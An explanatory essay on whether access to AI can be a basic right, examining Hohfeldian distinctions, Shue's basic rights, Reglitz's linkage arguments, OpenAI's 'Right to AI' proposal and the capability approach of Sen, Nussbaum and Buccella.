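# Whether access to AI can be a basic right, and what such a right would demand

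## What a right to AI access would be

The "right to AI" is the idea that people are entitled to artificial intelligence, above all to generative systems such as chatbots, which produce text, images or computer code on request. The phrase entered policy debate in the mid-2020s. Company executives, scholars and legislators now use it, or the related "right to compute", for three quite different claims.

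Some writers use "a right to AI access" to mean that someone must ensure each person has a usable AI service. *To get AI right, it should be a right* (Lehane, 2025) asserts this right for everyone; Lehane is head of policy at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Others mean a right to use AI without interference, which belongs to anyone who already has the means to use it. Montana's Right to Compute Act, discussed in *Should AI Laws Be Subject To A Higher Standard?* (Frazier and Cotton, 2026), is a law of this kind. *Position* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) uses "Right to AI" for a right to share in governing the technology, held by every individual and community that AI affects.

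A person can have access to AI without having a say in decisions about it, or have a say without having access. A government could give every resident a free chatbot without letting them decide anything about it, and a citizens' council could set rules for a system that half its members cannot afford. OpenAI's *Our principles* presents access for everyone and democratic decisions about AI as separate commitments, the second "in addition to" the first.

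### Claims, liberties and powers

The usual way to distinguish such claims comes from the American legal theorist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld. In *Fundamental Legal Conceptions* (1919), he complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several quite different relations between people, and set out to separate them.

A claim right places a duty on someone else. If X has a right that Y stay off X's land, then Y has a duty to X to stay off, and the right and the duty are the same fact. To find out whether someone has a claim, one looks for whoever has the duty. Someone who has paid for a month of access to a chatbot has a claim to that access, and the company has a duty to provide it.

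A liberty, which Hohfeld called a "privilege", is only the absence of a duty not to do something. In Hohfeld's example, the owners of a shrimp salad tell X to eat it if X can, but they do not agree to keep out of the way. X wrongs nobody by eating the salad, and an owner who holds on to the dish so firmly that X goes hungry does not wrong X either. Similarly, where no law forbids chatbots, people are at liberty to use them, but it does not follow from this alone that any company must open an account for them, or even that others must not get in their way. Hohfeld criticized an English judge, Lord Lindley, for making this mistake. Lindley inferred from a man's liberty to earn a living that everyone else has a general duty not to prevent it, and gave no argument for that duty. Whether to add such a duty is, in Hohfeld's words, a question of "justice and policy". The right to use AI without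 interference therefore combines a liberty to use it with a claim that others, chiefly the state, not obstruct the use, and that claim needs a separate argument.

A power is an ability to change what people owe one another. Suppose A mails B an offer to sell some land for ten thousand dollars. B can now bind both of them to a sale by mailing an acceptance. If the land is worth fifteen thousand, Hohfeld reckons that B's power is worth about five thousand before B has done anything. A vote is a power in the same sense, and Mushkani and colleagues call the right they propose a "power right".

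Hohfeld's innkeeper is the closest parallel to an AI company. Hohfeld argues that an innkeeper has no standing duty to house all travellers, but any traveller who asks for a room and offers to pay puts the innkeeper under a duty to provide one. The innkeeper can avoid being put under such duties only by going out of business. A law that treated AI companies like innkeepers would give secure access to every paying customer but nothing to people who cannot pay. This right would be weaker than a right to be supplied with AI but much stronger than a liberty to use it.

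Most familiar rights combine several of these elements, and a right to AI could too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights, which compares such combinations to molecules made of atoms, adds a fourth element, immunity, or freedom from other people's powers. Problems arise when someone argues for one element and then assumes another, which ordinary usage makes easy to do. *Access to Generative AI* (Reslan, Malfacini and Chen, 2026) describes how a technology can begin as a "privilege", meaning a luxury of the wealthy, and become a right once the lack of it keeps people from taking part in society. In Hohfeld's vocabulary, this is a change from a liberty to buy the technology to a claim to have it.

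### Where a right comes from, and what it asks of others

Rights also differ in their source. A friend who promises to help someone move house and doesn't show up has broken a moral duty, but no court would enforce it. A shop that refuses a refund for a broken kettle may be violating a legal right, which exists because a legislature created it. In *Standard Threats*, the philosopher Anthony Reeves (2015) describes a human right as a moral claim that people have because they are human. It does not arise from a promise or a contract, and it is distinct from any law.

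The subscriber's claim to a month of service is not a human right. A company that chooses to offer a free chatbot does not create a human right to it either, and is at liberty to withdraw the offer unless a contract or a law provides otherwise. But the newness of AI does not by itself rule out a human right to it. Reeves allows that some human rights may operate only in certain social conditions, and gives a right to advanced education as an example. A legislature could also create a legal right to AI, as it might create one to free bus travel for pensioners, even if no one thought that all human beings had a moral claim to it.

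A right can impose two kinds of duty on others. A negative duty is a duty not to interfere, such as the duty not to hold a swimmer's head under water. A positive duty is a duty to provide or to help, such as a lifeguard's duty to pull the swimmer out. In *Basic Rights* (1980), the American philosopher Henry Shue argued against sorting rights themselves this way, with free speech as cheap and negative and food or schooling as expensive and positive. According to the Oxford University Press blog's summary of his argument, even the supposedly negative political rights depend on police, legal services and courts.

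Shue's argument that rights against interference also carry positive duties applies to AI. If a ministry blocks a lawful AI service, the service's users need a judge who will hear them and officials who will obey the ruling, and taxpayers fund both. But this does not make a right to use AI without interference as expensive as a right to be supplied with AI, which also obliges someone to pay for computing each time a person uses it.

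### What "basic" means

In Shue's narrow sense, rights are basic if "enjoyment of them is essential to the enjoyment of all other rights". Physical security is basic because nobody really enjoys a right of assembly, whatever the constitution provides, if thugs beat up anyone who attends a public meeting. Shue made the same argument for subsistence. As the Oxford University Press blog puts it, "there are no functioning political rights for the prematurely dead." In the chapter *Security and Subsistence*, subsistence includes unpolluted air and water and adequate food and clothing.

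A right to AI would be basic in this sense only if people without AI could not securely enjoy their other rights. It would not be enough for AI to be extremely useful. Someone may care far more about music than about never having been mugged, but music fails this test because people without it can still vote, worship and own property in safety. In *What Does It Mean To Enjoy Something As a Right?*, Yonehara (2021) discusses critics, including Thomas Pogge, who deny that there are any basic rights in Shue's sense.

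In public debate, "basic" mostly means "very important". Lehane uses this loose sense when he calls AI a "basic building block" and compares it to electricity and clean water. He also writes that other rights "will flow" from access to AI, which sounds closer to Shue's sense. The threshold that Reslan, Malfacini and Chen describe falls between the two, since a person shut out of much of social life has lost a great deal but not every other right. Even if AI fails Shue's test, people could still have a more modest, derivative right to it because a particular right they already hold, such as the right to a fair hearing, has come to depend on AI.

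For Shue, a right gives people the basis for a justified demand that society guarantee their actual enjoyment of something against "standard threats". A guarantee that exists only on paper is not enough. Society must protect people against ordinary and predictable dangers, but it cannot shield them from every possible one. Reeves points out that Shue never fully explained the idea of a standard threat, and tries to complete it. On Reeves's account, an institution typically violates a human right when it lets the risk to a protected interest rise above an acceptable background level, whether or not harm follows.

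Reeves compares two states. In one, a private citizen kidnaps and tortures a neighbour even though the police work well. In the other, the same crime follows a string of similar cases in a region where the authorities do not reliably investigate. The victims suffer equally, but only the second state seems to have violated a human right. By the same reasoning, a chatbot going down for an afternoon would not violate a right to AI, just as a fatal accident on reasonably safe roads does not violate a human right. But if price or missing coverage predictably kept most people in a district from using any AI, that would seem to violate it. The standard threats to access would presumably include price, missing coverage, poor support for the local language and the sudden closure of an account.

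### What "access" means

Even a precise claim to "access" leaves open what the holder gets. The lowest level is a free chatbot, with usage limits that the company sets and can change. A paid subscription raises the limits and usually brings stronger models. The highest level is access to frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Lehane excludes "unmediated access" to them from the right and asks instead for useful free tools. OpenAI has kept to that position, writing in a later document quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that taking part in the AI economy "should not depend on access to the most powerful models".

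A government could instead give each person a monthly allowance of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure and price use. A token is about as long as a short word or part of one. The law scholar Kevin Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, illustrates the difference with an invented restaurant owner, Maria, in Laredo, Texas. Her landlord, insurer and largest competitor all use AI against her interests, while she has a free chatbot that cuts her off after five exchanges. Under Frazier's plan she would get a publicly funded allowance to spend on any certified model. Frazier contrasts this with "Universal Basic Compute", an idea of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, under which every citizen would receive a monthly share of a single company's model. Maria might receive the same number of tokens under Altman's scheme, but she could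 not take them to another company.

Or access may mean possession of the model itself. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the "weights", anyone can download and run without the maker's permission. No company can cut off a person who has a copy. Running it is another matter, and here the useful distinction comes from Irene Solaiman, head of global policy at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a talk, Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, separated models that are available from models that are accessible, and named three things that turn the one into the other:

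- Resourcing is the hardware, or the price per token, that use requires. Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, is available to anybody with a connection, yet running it takes more computing than many people can pay for.
- Technical usability is the means of getting at the model: a text box, an app, or an interface through which other software can call it. Solaiman asked the audience who had used a language model through a text box and who had hosted one with their own code, and far fewer had done the second. ChatGPT, whose weights are not public, reaches people with no technical background because it has the text box.
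- Utility is whether the model is any good for the person using it. Language is Solaiman's main example. A farmer whose only language has little written text online may have a phone, a signal and a free account, and still get nothing worth reading.

By these measures, whether a model is "open" or "closed" is a poor guide to who can use it. A right to download weights would help a university laboratory more than Maria. Users also need a device, a connection, and enough skill to ask a useful question and notice a bad answer. Solaiman's scheme covers these needs less, but a guarantee of access would have to account for them. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, from April 2026, includes training in its one-line definition of the "Right to AI", alongside affordable and widespread availability.

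### The questions a coherent right must answer

Reeves breaks any human right into a protected interest, a duty, someone who bears the duty, and a standard of conduct for that bearer. A proposed right to AI should specify each of these, as well as who holds the right, what it would cost, and what its limits are.

- Who holds it? It could be every human being, the residents of one country, or communities as well as individuals. Help Net Security's *Should AI access be treated as a civil right across generations?* covers a proposal for an "intergenerational civil right", which brings in people not yet born.
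- What is it a right to? The answer has to name a kind of access, with a level and a quality, or else name something other than access.
- Who owes it? Candidates are the holder's own government, the companies that run the models, and richer states. If the answer is nobody in particular, then by Hohfeld's test there is no claim right.
- Why do they owe it? The ground might be that other rights depend on AI, that people without it cannot take part in society, or that the public's data went into making it.
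- Can they meet it? The proposal that Help Net Security describes starts from limits on energy, network capacity and computing. Reeves notes an ambiguity here that is easy to miss. When a state cannot deliver, it may owe nothing, or it may owe the thing and have a good excuse, and only in the second case has it wronged anyone.
- What limits it? Few rights are absolute, and the features that open a model to ordinary users open it to dangerous ones. Solaiman observes that the expense of running large open-weight models keeps out some researchers and some harmful actors alike.

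There are four competing views on a right to AI access. The first is that access to AI is a basic right because people can no longer securely enjoy their other rights without it. The second, the capabilities view, is that societies owe people real abilities, such as being able to understand a contract or get a diagnosis, and that AI is one of several means to these. The third, held by sceptics, is that people have a liberty to use AI but no one clearly has a duty to provide it. The fourth is that access without a share in control leaves people dependent on the providers. Mushkani and colleagues take this view, and they put people who merely consume AI services on the lowest rung of their ladder of participation.

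## The case that AI access is a basic right

The most developed argument for a right to AI access adapts a linkage argument that philosophers had already made for the internet. People who make linkage arguments start from a right that nearly everybody accepts, try to show that people cannot securely enjoy it without something more disputed, and conclude that there is a right to that thing too. Shue defended a right to subsistence this way. Merten Reglitz, a philosopher at the University of Birmingham, has done the same for internet access in two articles and a book.

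### Reglitz's argument for the internet

In *The Human Right to Free Internet Access*, Reglitz (2020) begins with political rights. "Free" means both that nobody monitors or censors the connection and that people who cannot afford one get it without charge. Reglitz argues that once much of political life has moved online, people who are offline still formally have freedom of speech, but they are like people without megaphones in a crowd where others have them. For example, when Rio de Janeiro planned to demolish a school before the 2016 Olympics, Beatriz Ehlers, a student there, started a campaign on a website through which citizens lobby officials. Thousands of people signed up, and the city dropped the plan within 72 hours. Reglitz grants that Ehlers had other ways to protest, but argues that people who have only the older ways no longer get a fair chance to be heard.

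Reglitz (2023), in *The socio-economic argument for the human right to internet access*, extended the case to education, health care, work and social security, and set it out in steps. Slightly reworded, they are:

1. Everyone has socio-economic human rights, such as rights to education, health care and social security.
2. Internet access is practically indispensable for an adequate opportunity to enjoy many of these rights.
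3. Anyone who endorses an end has very strong reason to endorse the means it requires.
4. There is therefore very strong reason to accept a human right to internet access.

The third premise only requires consistency. James Nickel, an American philosopher of human rights whose work Reglitz builds on, compares it in *Linkage Arguments For and Against Rights* (2021) to wanting a working office computer, which gives a person reason to get a screen and a source of electricity. Reglitz models the whole pattern of argument on the right to a nationality. In a world of states, people depend on states for protection, so a stateless person's right to life and liberty is extremely fragile. This is why there is also a human right to a nationality.

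The second premise is much harder to establish, because usefulness is not enough. A large sum of money would help anyone's education by paying for private tutors, but nobody owes anyone that money. Reglitz thinks basic schooling is different because people need it to use many of their other freedoms. The word "adequate" matters too. The human right to health covers basic care, not the best care on sale, so the internet has to be indispensable for even a modest enjoyment of these rights.

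### The same argument with AI in it

With AI in place of the internet, the argument runs:

1. Everyone has rights to a fair hearing, education, health care and information.
2. A capable AI service is practically indispensable for an adequate opportunity to enjoy many of these rights.
3. Anyone who endorses an end has very strong reason to endorse the means it requires.
4. There is therefore very strong reason to accept a right to AI access.

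Only the second premise is new. *Make access to AI a human right* (2025), a column in the newspaper Manila Bulletin, gives several examples that support it. In some, AI substitutes for a person who isn't available, as when a student learns chemistry in a district with no chemistry teacher or a farmer asks about pests in her own language. The column also argues that people need AI because institutions already use it on them. If software screens job applications and loan requests, an applicant without AI of her own has little chance of checking or contesting the result. The columnist responds to the remark that people survived without AI by saying that they also survived without electricity, until it became a condition of taking part in society.

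The parallel with the internet is weaker than it looks, though. Internet access became necessary partly because other people and institutions moved online. If a benefits office takes applications only through its website, someone without a connection cannot apply. Institutions have not moved onto AI in the same way. The office may use AI to sort applications, but applicants don't need AI to apply. This could change, for instance if offices came to deal mainly with applicants' software agents. At present AI is more like an adviser, and people do manage without advisers, though often badly.

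### Maria's three problems

Frazier's example of Maria, a restaurant owner with a limited free chatbot, is a useful test because she has three different problems. Her landlord's attorney used AI to draft an eviction notice, her insurer used it to deny a claim, and her largest competitor used it to run a cheaper supply chain and undercut her prices. Frazier uses her case to argue for federal policy rather than human rights, so the rights at stake have to be inferred.

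The eviction fits the linkage argument best. The accepted right is a fair hearing, which is worth little to a tenant who does not know which defences the law allows or how to raise them. Frazier points out that landlords hire attorneys while tenants don't, and reports that representation in "removal proceedings" cuts the likelihood of removal by 35 percentage points. In American law that phrase usually refers to deportation, so the figure may not describe tenants, and in any case it measures the effect of lawyers, not chatbots. For AI, Frazier cites Julian Nyarko, a law professor at Stanford, who found that law professors preferred AI answers to complex legal questions over their fellow professors' answers 75 percent of the time. That is good evidence that a strong model could explain Maria's position to her, but weaker evidence that it could get her through a hearing, where she has to find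 documents, meet deadlines and answer a judge.

The landlord's own use of AI matters little here. It made the notice cheaper to write, but the landlord could hire a lawyer long before chatbots existed, and Maria could not. She lacks legal help, and AI is a new way to get some.

The insurance denial is less clear because the right at stake depends on the policy. If it is health cover, the denial bears on a human right to health care. If it covers the restaurant's kitchen, Maria has a contractual claim and a reasonable expectation that someone will decide it on its merits. In either case, she needs the reason for the refusal and a way to challenge it. An AI service might give her both, but so might a law that makes insurers explain denials in plain words and lets a person review them. The Manila Bulletin columnist asks for a right to reach a human in finance, health and justice. Maria would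 have less need for AI of her own if such a law worked well.

The competitor violates no accepted right. In Hohfeld's terms, other restaurants are at liberty to undercut her, and buying tomatoes more cleverly does not wrong anybody. The right to work would cover her case only if it were stretched into a right to stay in business. Nickel describes this as a standard error in linkage arguments, where people inflate an accepted right until it needs a great deal of support but is no longer the right everyone accepted. There may be good reasons to help small firms get AI, but they are reasons of economic policy.

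### Indispensable or merely useful

Nickel says that disputes about linkage arguments usually centre on the premise that links the two rights, here premise 2. He calls support indispensable when it is "both greatly needed and irreplaceable", meaning that no practical alternative would adequately provide it. It need not be indispensable every time, just as surgeons cannot do without scalpels even though some operations need none. Indispensable support gives a nearly conclusive reason to recognise the supporting right, while very useful support gives a good reason that must be weighed against others. Nickel thinks that free public education gives substantial but possibly not indispensable support to rights of political participation. If schooling is a doubtful case, it will be hard to show that a chatbot is indispensable.

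The obvious alternative to AI in Maria's eviction case is a lawyer, but whether a lawyer is a practical alternative depends on what "practical" means. If it means something a government could provide, AI is replaceable and the premise fails, because a government could pay for tenants' lawyers. If it means something Maria can get before her court date, AI may be her only help, since perhaps no government will pay for a lawyer by then. The second reading is closer to how people live, but it has the strange consequence that a government could turn AI into a human right by closing its legal aid offices. On the first reading, Maria's rights would depend on a reform that may never come.

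Iason Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who defend wide access to technology, lean towards the second reading. They work at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and state that the views are their own. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026), they argue that technology is often the best feasible way to meet a human right, even when others are conceivable, because aid money comes with conditions and institutional reform can take decades. Yet they concede that AI may not currently meet the condition of necessity for many standard uses. They suggest it might for forecasting extreme weather and coordinating help in emergencies. In both cases, a public agency would typically run the system, and the people it protects might never use it themselves.

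The best route for a defender of the right is probably to argue instead that AI access is *systemically* indispensable, a ground that Reglitz and Nickel both allow. Something is systemically indispensable when no single right depends on it, but a whole range of rights benefit from it so much that nothing else would do as well. Reglitz's example is a free press. Citizens could attend trials and follow parliament themselves, so no particular right strictly needs journalists, but journalists are by far the most effective way to keep a whole society informed. Reglitz (2024) argues in the chapter "Internet Access and Socio-economic Human Rights" that internet access also qualifies on this ground.

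AI access looks like a serious candidate for a basic right. For each thing Maria might want from AI there is a human alternative, such as a lawyer, an accountant, a translator, a tutor for her children or a nurse on the telephone. No government is likely to give everyone all of these, but a single AI service might do a tolerable part of each job. The case therefore depends on comparing costs and results, as Reglitz acknowledges, and that requires evidence. It would fail if AI advice turned out to be unreliable for the people who most need it, or if supplying it cost more than the human help it replaces.

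Nickel adds two cautions that matter for AI. The first is that a proposed right deserves credit only for the difference that recognising it would make. People hold political assemblies without a right of assembly, and many use chatbots without a right to AI. The right would add access for people the market misses and some security for those who now depend on a company's goodwill. The second is that rights compete. If a state paid for everyone's AI by cutting legal aid, the new right would damage the fair hearings that were supposed to justify it. Nickel calls this a negative linkage argument. It has the same form as a positive linkage argument, but it concerns how one right conflicts with another instead of supporting it.

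Nickel has also resisted loosening the test. The philosopher Pablo Gilabert proposed treating two rights as indivisible when each is highly useful to the other, but Nickel insisted in *Indivisibility and Linkage Arguments* that each must be indispensable to the other. Gilabert's looser standard would make it much easier to justify a right to AI, but also rights to many other things.

### OpenAI's "Right to AI"

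A linkage argument also has to specify a level of service, and OpenAI's proposal is a rough attempt to do that. In August 2025 Lehane gave the company's "Right to AI" six parts: compute, public benefit, choice, literacy, improvement and safety. He argued that, just as the Industrial Revolution led to social bargains such as public education, the minimum wage and social security, the present period will need rights of its own, with access to AI at the centre.

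His exclusion of "unmediated access" to frontier models is ambiguous. It could rule out only raw use without safeguards, but he contrasts it with useful free tools, which suggests that the right covers only a lower tier of service. The free tools are supposed to keep getting better, which is what he means by "improvement". People should also be able to move their data between providers.

The exclusion is consistent with Reglitz's argument that rights guarantee an adequate level, not the maximum. It fits less well with the idea that people need AI because others use it against them. In a lawsuit, the value of Maria's tool depends partly on how good the landlord's is. Reglitz discusses such goods, which philosophers call positional. A university degree, for example, is worth less in the job market when more competitors have one. If Maria's free assistant is always a generation behind the one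 the landlord's attorney uses, a guaranteed minimum may not narrow the gap between them. A defender of the minimum can reply, following John Rawls, whom Reglitz cites on this point, that people are entitled to a fair opportunity to use their basic freedoms, not to exactly equal means for using them. Few people think every court hearing between rich and poor litigants is unfair because their lawyers differ in skill, but most would call a hearing unfair if one side had no help at all.

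Lehane assigns most of the duties to governments. He asks them to open their data sets to AI developers, speed up planning for power plants and data centres, teach AI skills and change procurement rules that favour established contractors. Several of these would help OpenAI's business whether or not anyone had a right to AI. He does not commit the company to keeping its free service, and he does not argue for the second premise, that other rights depend on AI.

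### Basic in Shue's sense, or derivative

Even a successful linkage argument would not make AI access basic in Shue's strict sense, as a condition of enjoying every other right. Reglitz concedes the same about internet access in a footnote to *Human Rights as Protections of a Minimally Decent Human Life*, the opening chapter of Reglitz (2024), and adds that Shue did not count public education as basic either. Shue's list consists of security, subsistence and liberty.

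The concession also comes very close to showing that people can enjoy rights without AI. Most people reach AI through the internet. If nobody could enjoy any right without AI, and nobody could use AI without a connection, then nobody could enjoy any right without a connection, which Reglitz denies. Models that run on a person's own computer complicate this argument slightly, since they work offline once downloaded. But looking at AI directly leads to the same conclusion, because someone who has never used a chatbot can still be safe from assault, eat, vote and worship.

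AI access could still be a derivative right, and such rights can be important. The right to a fair trial, for example, is derivative on this account because it exists largely to stop governments from using criminal law against their opponents. Reglitz also distinguishes a right's justification from its content. The right to internet access is justified wholly by other rights, but its content is distinct because no existing right covers everything a connection does. If the second premise holds, AI access is better described as a derivative right of high priority than as a "basic right."

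### Cerf's objection

Vinton Cerf, an engineer often called one of the fathers of the internet, rejected this way of thinking in 2012. "Technology is an enabler of rights, not a right itself," he wrote. On Cerf's view, human rights protect things that people need directly for healthy and meaningful lives, such as freedom from torture or freedom of conscience. A technology is a tool that serves these ends until another replaces it. Reglitz illustrates the worry with cars. People have a right to free movement, and a car helps a lot with that, but nobody has a human right to a car.

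Reglitz answers that many recognised human rights are rights to enablers. UNESCO has declared a human right to literacy, and people value literacy mostly for what it lets them do. Nationality and trade union membership are also means to other ends, and both are modern. Recognising rights to enablers would not turn every useful device into a human right, because few things are indispensable to a minimally decent life.

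In reply to the point about time, Reglitz distinguishes the aim of a human right from its content. The aim of the right to health is always that people should get whatever treatment their society can offer for preventable suffering, but its content changes. Poor Romans had a moral claim to Roman medicine, though few people in Rome would have agreed, and no claim to antibiotics. Once laboratories had developed Covid-19 vaccines and factories could make them cheaply enough, the right to health came to include them. The internet may one day become obsolete, as the horse did, but states and capitalism may also disappear, and people have rights to a nationality and to form unions while they last.

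This defeats Cerf's objection as a general rule, but it does not show that AI qualifies. The vaccine example also weakens the case for a separate right to AI, because the right to health already covered vaccines and nobody needed to declare a new right to them. Similarly, the right to a fair hearing might require a court to give unrepresented tenants a legal assistant, and the right to education might require a school to give its pupils a tutor. Some of this help could be run by AI without any "right to AI". Under these older rights, Maria could demand help only with her eviction, while a standalone right would give her a general tool to use as she sees fit. Reglitz argues for a standalone right to the internet on the ground that its importance does not reduce to any one other right, and a defender of a standalone right to AI would have to argue the same about AI.

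### Claims that do not start from need

Some arguments for access would hold even if people could manage without AI. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a right that also covers energy use, and argues for it partly from where AI comes from. Developers train models on texts, images and research that the public produced over centuries, and large models could not exist without that material. The paper points to copyrights and patents, which expire so that works and inventions return to the public, and to libraries, which lend books to rich and poor alike. It concludes that selling AI only to those who can pay privatises what the public made.

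The argument is strong against a company that claims its model is entirely its own creation, but weaker as a ground for access. When a copyright expires, everyone becomes free to copy the book, but no publisher has to print it. By that analogy, the public might expect old models to become free to download after some years, which is much less than access to a service today. The library is a closer fit, but taxpayers fund libraries, so the duty it suggests would fall on governments. And if contributing is what gives people a claim to access, those who wrote the most online have the strongest claim. Solaiman's point about languages with little written text applies here, because their speakers contributed least to the training data and are often the people models serve worst.

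Gabriel and Kasirzadeh try to answer this last difficulty with the broadest of the arguments for sharing AI. They claim that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies. They begin with the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who developed forceps for difficult births in the early 1600s. The family kept the forceps secret for more than three generations to protect its business, though they could have saved women and babies who died in that time. Volvo, by contrast, let other manufacturers use its 1959 three-point seat belt without royalties. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments for their claim, and each has a gap that they hope the others fill.

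The argument from human rights repeats the linkage argument, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that it no longer applies once everyone's basic needs are met. The argument from beneficence has no such limit. It holds that people who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it, and that the developers of a powerful technology are often in that position. Critics will answer that advanced AI is expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost is small relative to the possible gain, though some philosophers think the absolute cost to the giver also matters.

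Their argument from circumstances of birth starts from the fact that a child in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one in a high-income country. Nobody chooses where to be born, so the inequality is unfair, and sharing technology is one way to reduce it. Many people will accept that the inequality is unfair but doubt that those who did not cause it have a duty to reduce it.

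The argument from the "global tree of knowledge" resembles Crowcroft's but is broader. Developers draw on centuries of science and on the work of living people, including teachers, miners and the taxpayers who fund universities and power grids. Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher, held that merely receiving a public benefit does not oblige anyone to pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies do more than receive public knowledge, since they process it on an industrial scale for profit. Some people, such as fishers and small children, may have contributed nothing, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that nobody could sort out contributions person by person, so the best practical course is to include everyone. That is a sensible administrative rule, but it does not show that each person has earned a share.

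The last argument concerns the world economy. Trade and property rules bind people everywhere and shape their lives without their consent. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think these rules are unjust, and that those who benefit from them, including AI developers, therefore share a duty to remedy the injustice. Someone who thinks the present trading system is broadly fair will not be persuaded, and even someone who accepts the argument may wonder why the remedy should be AI rather than lower tariffs or debt relief.

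Together the five make a strong case against the view that AI's inventors are entitled to its whole benefit, which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh set out to reject. Their employer would be among those who owe something, so the conclusion does not simply serve its interests, although they leave open how it should meet that obligation and accept ordinary sales as one way to do so where prices do not shut people out. But a right to benefit from AI is not a right to use it. They say that people may receive the benefit indirectly, through a state or another intermediary, or as a share of the financial returns. A government that taxed AI companies and spent the money on clinics and schools could meet the claim without giving Maria any more exchanges with a chatbot.

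## The capabilities view: what people are owed is ability

If a government could give people their share of AI's benefits in the form of clinics and schools, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh allow, then access to AI may be the wrong thing to claim. The capability approach offers an alternative. The economist Amartya Sen set out its main idea in his 1979 lecture "Equality of What?", and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later used it to build a theory of what governments owe their citizens. Both judge how well a society treats people by what they are actually able to do and be, and they value incomes, goods and devices as means to that end.

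### From a thing to an ability

Bicycles are the usual example in this literature, and *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) uses them to show how a resource becomes an ability. A bicycle is a resource. Whether it helps its owner get around depends on conversion factors, the conditions that decide whether a resource becomes an ability. These can be personal, such as balance and having learned to ride, social, such as a custom that women do not cycle, or environmental, such as climate. A bicycle greatly expands what its owner can do in the Netherlands, which has good cycle paths, but its owner may be no more mobile in a desert. The ability to get around is the capability. Riding to work is a "functioning", which is what a person actually does, and someone with the capability is free to walk instead.

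*Human Rights and Capabilities* (Sen, 2005) uses Mahatma Gandhi's fasts against British rule in India to explain why that last freedom matters. Gandhi was as undernourished while fasting as a famine victim, but unlike the victim, he could have eaten.

Suppose a city gives two tenants the same chatbot account on the day each receives an eviction notice. One reads English easily, owns a laptop and has free evenings, and her court accepts documents online. The other mostly speaks K'iche', a Mayan language with little written text online. He shares a phone with his brother, works nights, and has to file on paper at a courthouse two bus rides away. She may well use the account to prepare a defence, but the same account hardly improves his ability to keep his home. An interpreter or a day's paid leave might help him more than a better model would.

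Sen adds that people's needs depend on what others have. Adam Smith noticed that the clothes a person needs "to appear in public without shame" vary with what other people in that society wear. AI could change people's needs in the same way. Once most applicants for a job send letters that AI has polished, an ordinary letter that would have been good enough a few years earlier may look careless. An applicant would then need AI more because other applicants use it.

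### A fixed list or an open one

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice* (Sahebi and Formosa, 2025) lists Nussbaum's ten central capabilities. They are the abilities to live a life of normal length, to be healthy, to be safe from violence, to use one's mind and senses, to form emotional attachments, to plan one's own life, to belong among other people, to live in relation to animals and nature, to play, and to have some control over one's political and material environment. Nussbaum holds that governments must bring every citizen up to a threshold level of each, though Ratti and Graves remark that it is not clear where this threshold lies. She presents the theory as a version of human rights theory. According to Advicenow's *Capabilities as fundamental entitlements*, a summary of her work, she holds that securing a right such as free speech means putting each person in a position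 to exercise it.

Sen accepts lists of capabilities and has drawn up several, but he objects to a single final list that theorists settle for every society without public discussion. A capability left off such a list would never be given weight for any purpose. Sen notes that when India became independent in 1947, it could reasonably concentrate on elementary education and basic health and not worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country. Since then, he writes, access to the web has become "a very important capability" for all Indians.

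The disagreement affects how AI could enter the theory. For Nussbaum, AI has to come under one of the ten headings, for example as a means to health or to control over one's environment. On Sen's approach, a society could decide after public debate that being able to use AI is itself a capability worth listing, much as Sen does with the web, and could remove it from the list when something better came along.

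In *Elements of a Theory of Human Rights* (2004), Sen sets two conditions for a freedom to be the subject of a human right. It must be important enough that others ought to pay attention to it, and others must be able to influence it. Freedom from assault and the freedom to get medical care for a serious illness meet both conditions. Freedom from telephone calls by neighbours one detests is not important enough. Tranquillity may be extremely important to a person, but other people cannot do much to bring it about.

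Access to a chatbot easily meets the condition about influence, since governments can buy accounts. It is harder to say whether access is important enough, because much of its importance comes from other freedoms, such as being able to understand a court summons. Being able to understand a summons meets both conditions without any argument about chatbots, so it is the better subject for a right.

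Sen does not think capabilities cover everything human rights protect. Given equal care, women tend to live longer than men, so someone who valued only an equal capability to live long could argue for giving men more medical attention. Sen objects that this would be an unfair process, whatever its effect on life expectancy. Similarly, if a benefits office replaced its hearings with an AI system that made fewer mistakes than its officials did, claimants would be more likely to get the money they need but would lose the chance to put their case to a person. The capability approach cannot fully explain what is wrong with that loss, so a right to a hearing needs a separate defence.

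### Buccella's argument that justice requires access

The philosopher Alessandra Buccella has used Nussbaum's theory to argue for access to AI itself. Buccella (2022), in *“AI for all” is a matter of social justice*, sets the argument out in numbered steps, which run as follows with the wording slightly simplified:

- P1. Radically transformative technologies change what some capabilities are, and what people need in order to have and use them.
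- P2. AI does this to some capabilities merely by existing.
- C1. So AI is a radically transformative technology.
- P3. A society is just if every member has the fundamental capabilities.
- P4. To grant a capability, a society must meet the conditions for having it, using it and opting out of it.
- P5. To meet those conditions, a society must provide practical and intellectual access to them.
- P6. One way in which a radically transformative technology changes a capability is by itself becoming one of its conditions.
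- P7. So to grant the capabilities that AI has transformed, a society must provide practical and intellectual access to AI.
- C2. So a society in which AI has transformed some capabilities is just only if it provides this access to all its members.

Two of the steps need repair, but both are easy to fix. C1 follows if P1 defines transformative technologies, as Buccella elsewhere takes it to, but not if P1 merely describes them, since other things might change capabilities too. P3 has to say "only if" to support the conclusion, and Buccella clearly means it that way.

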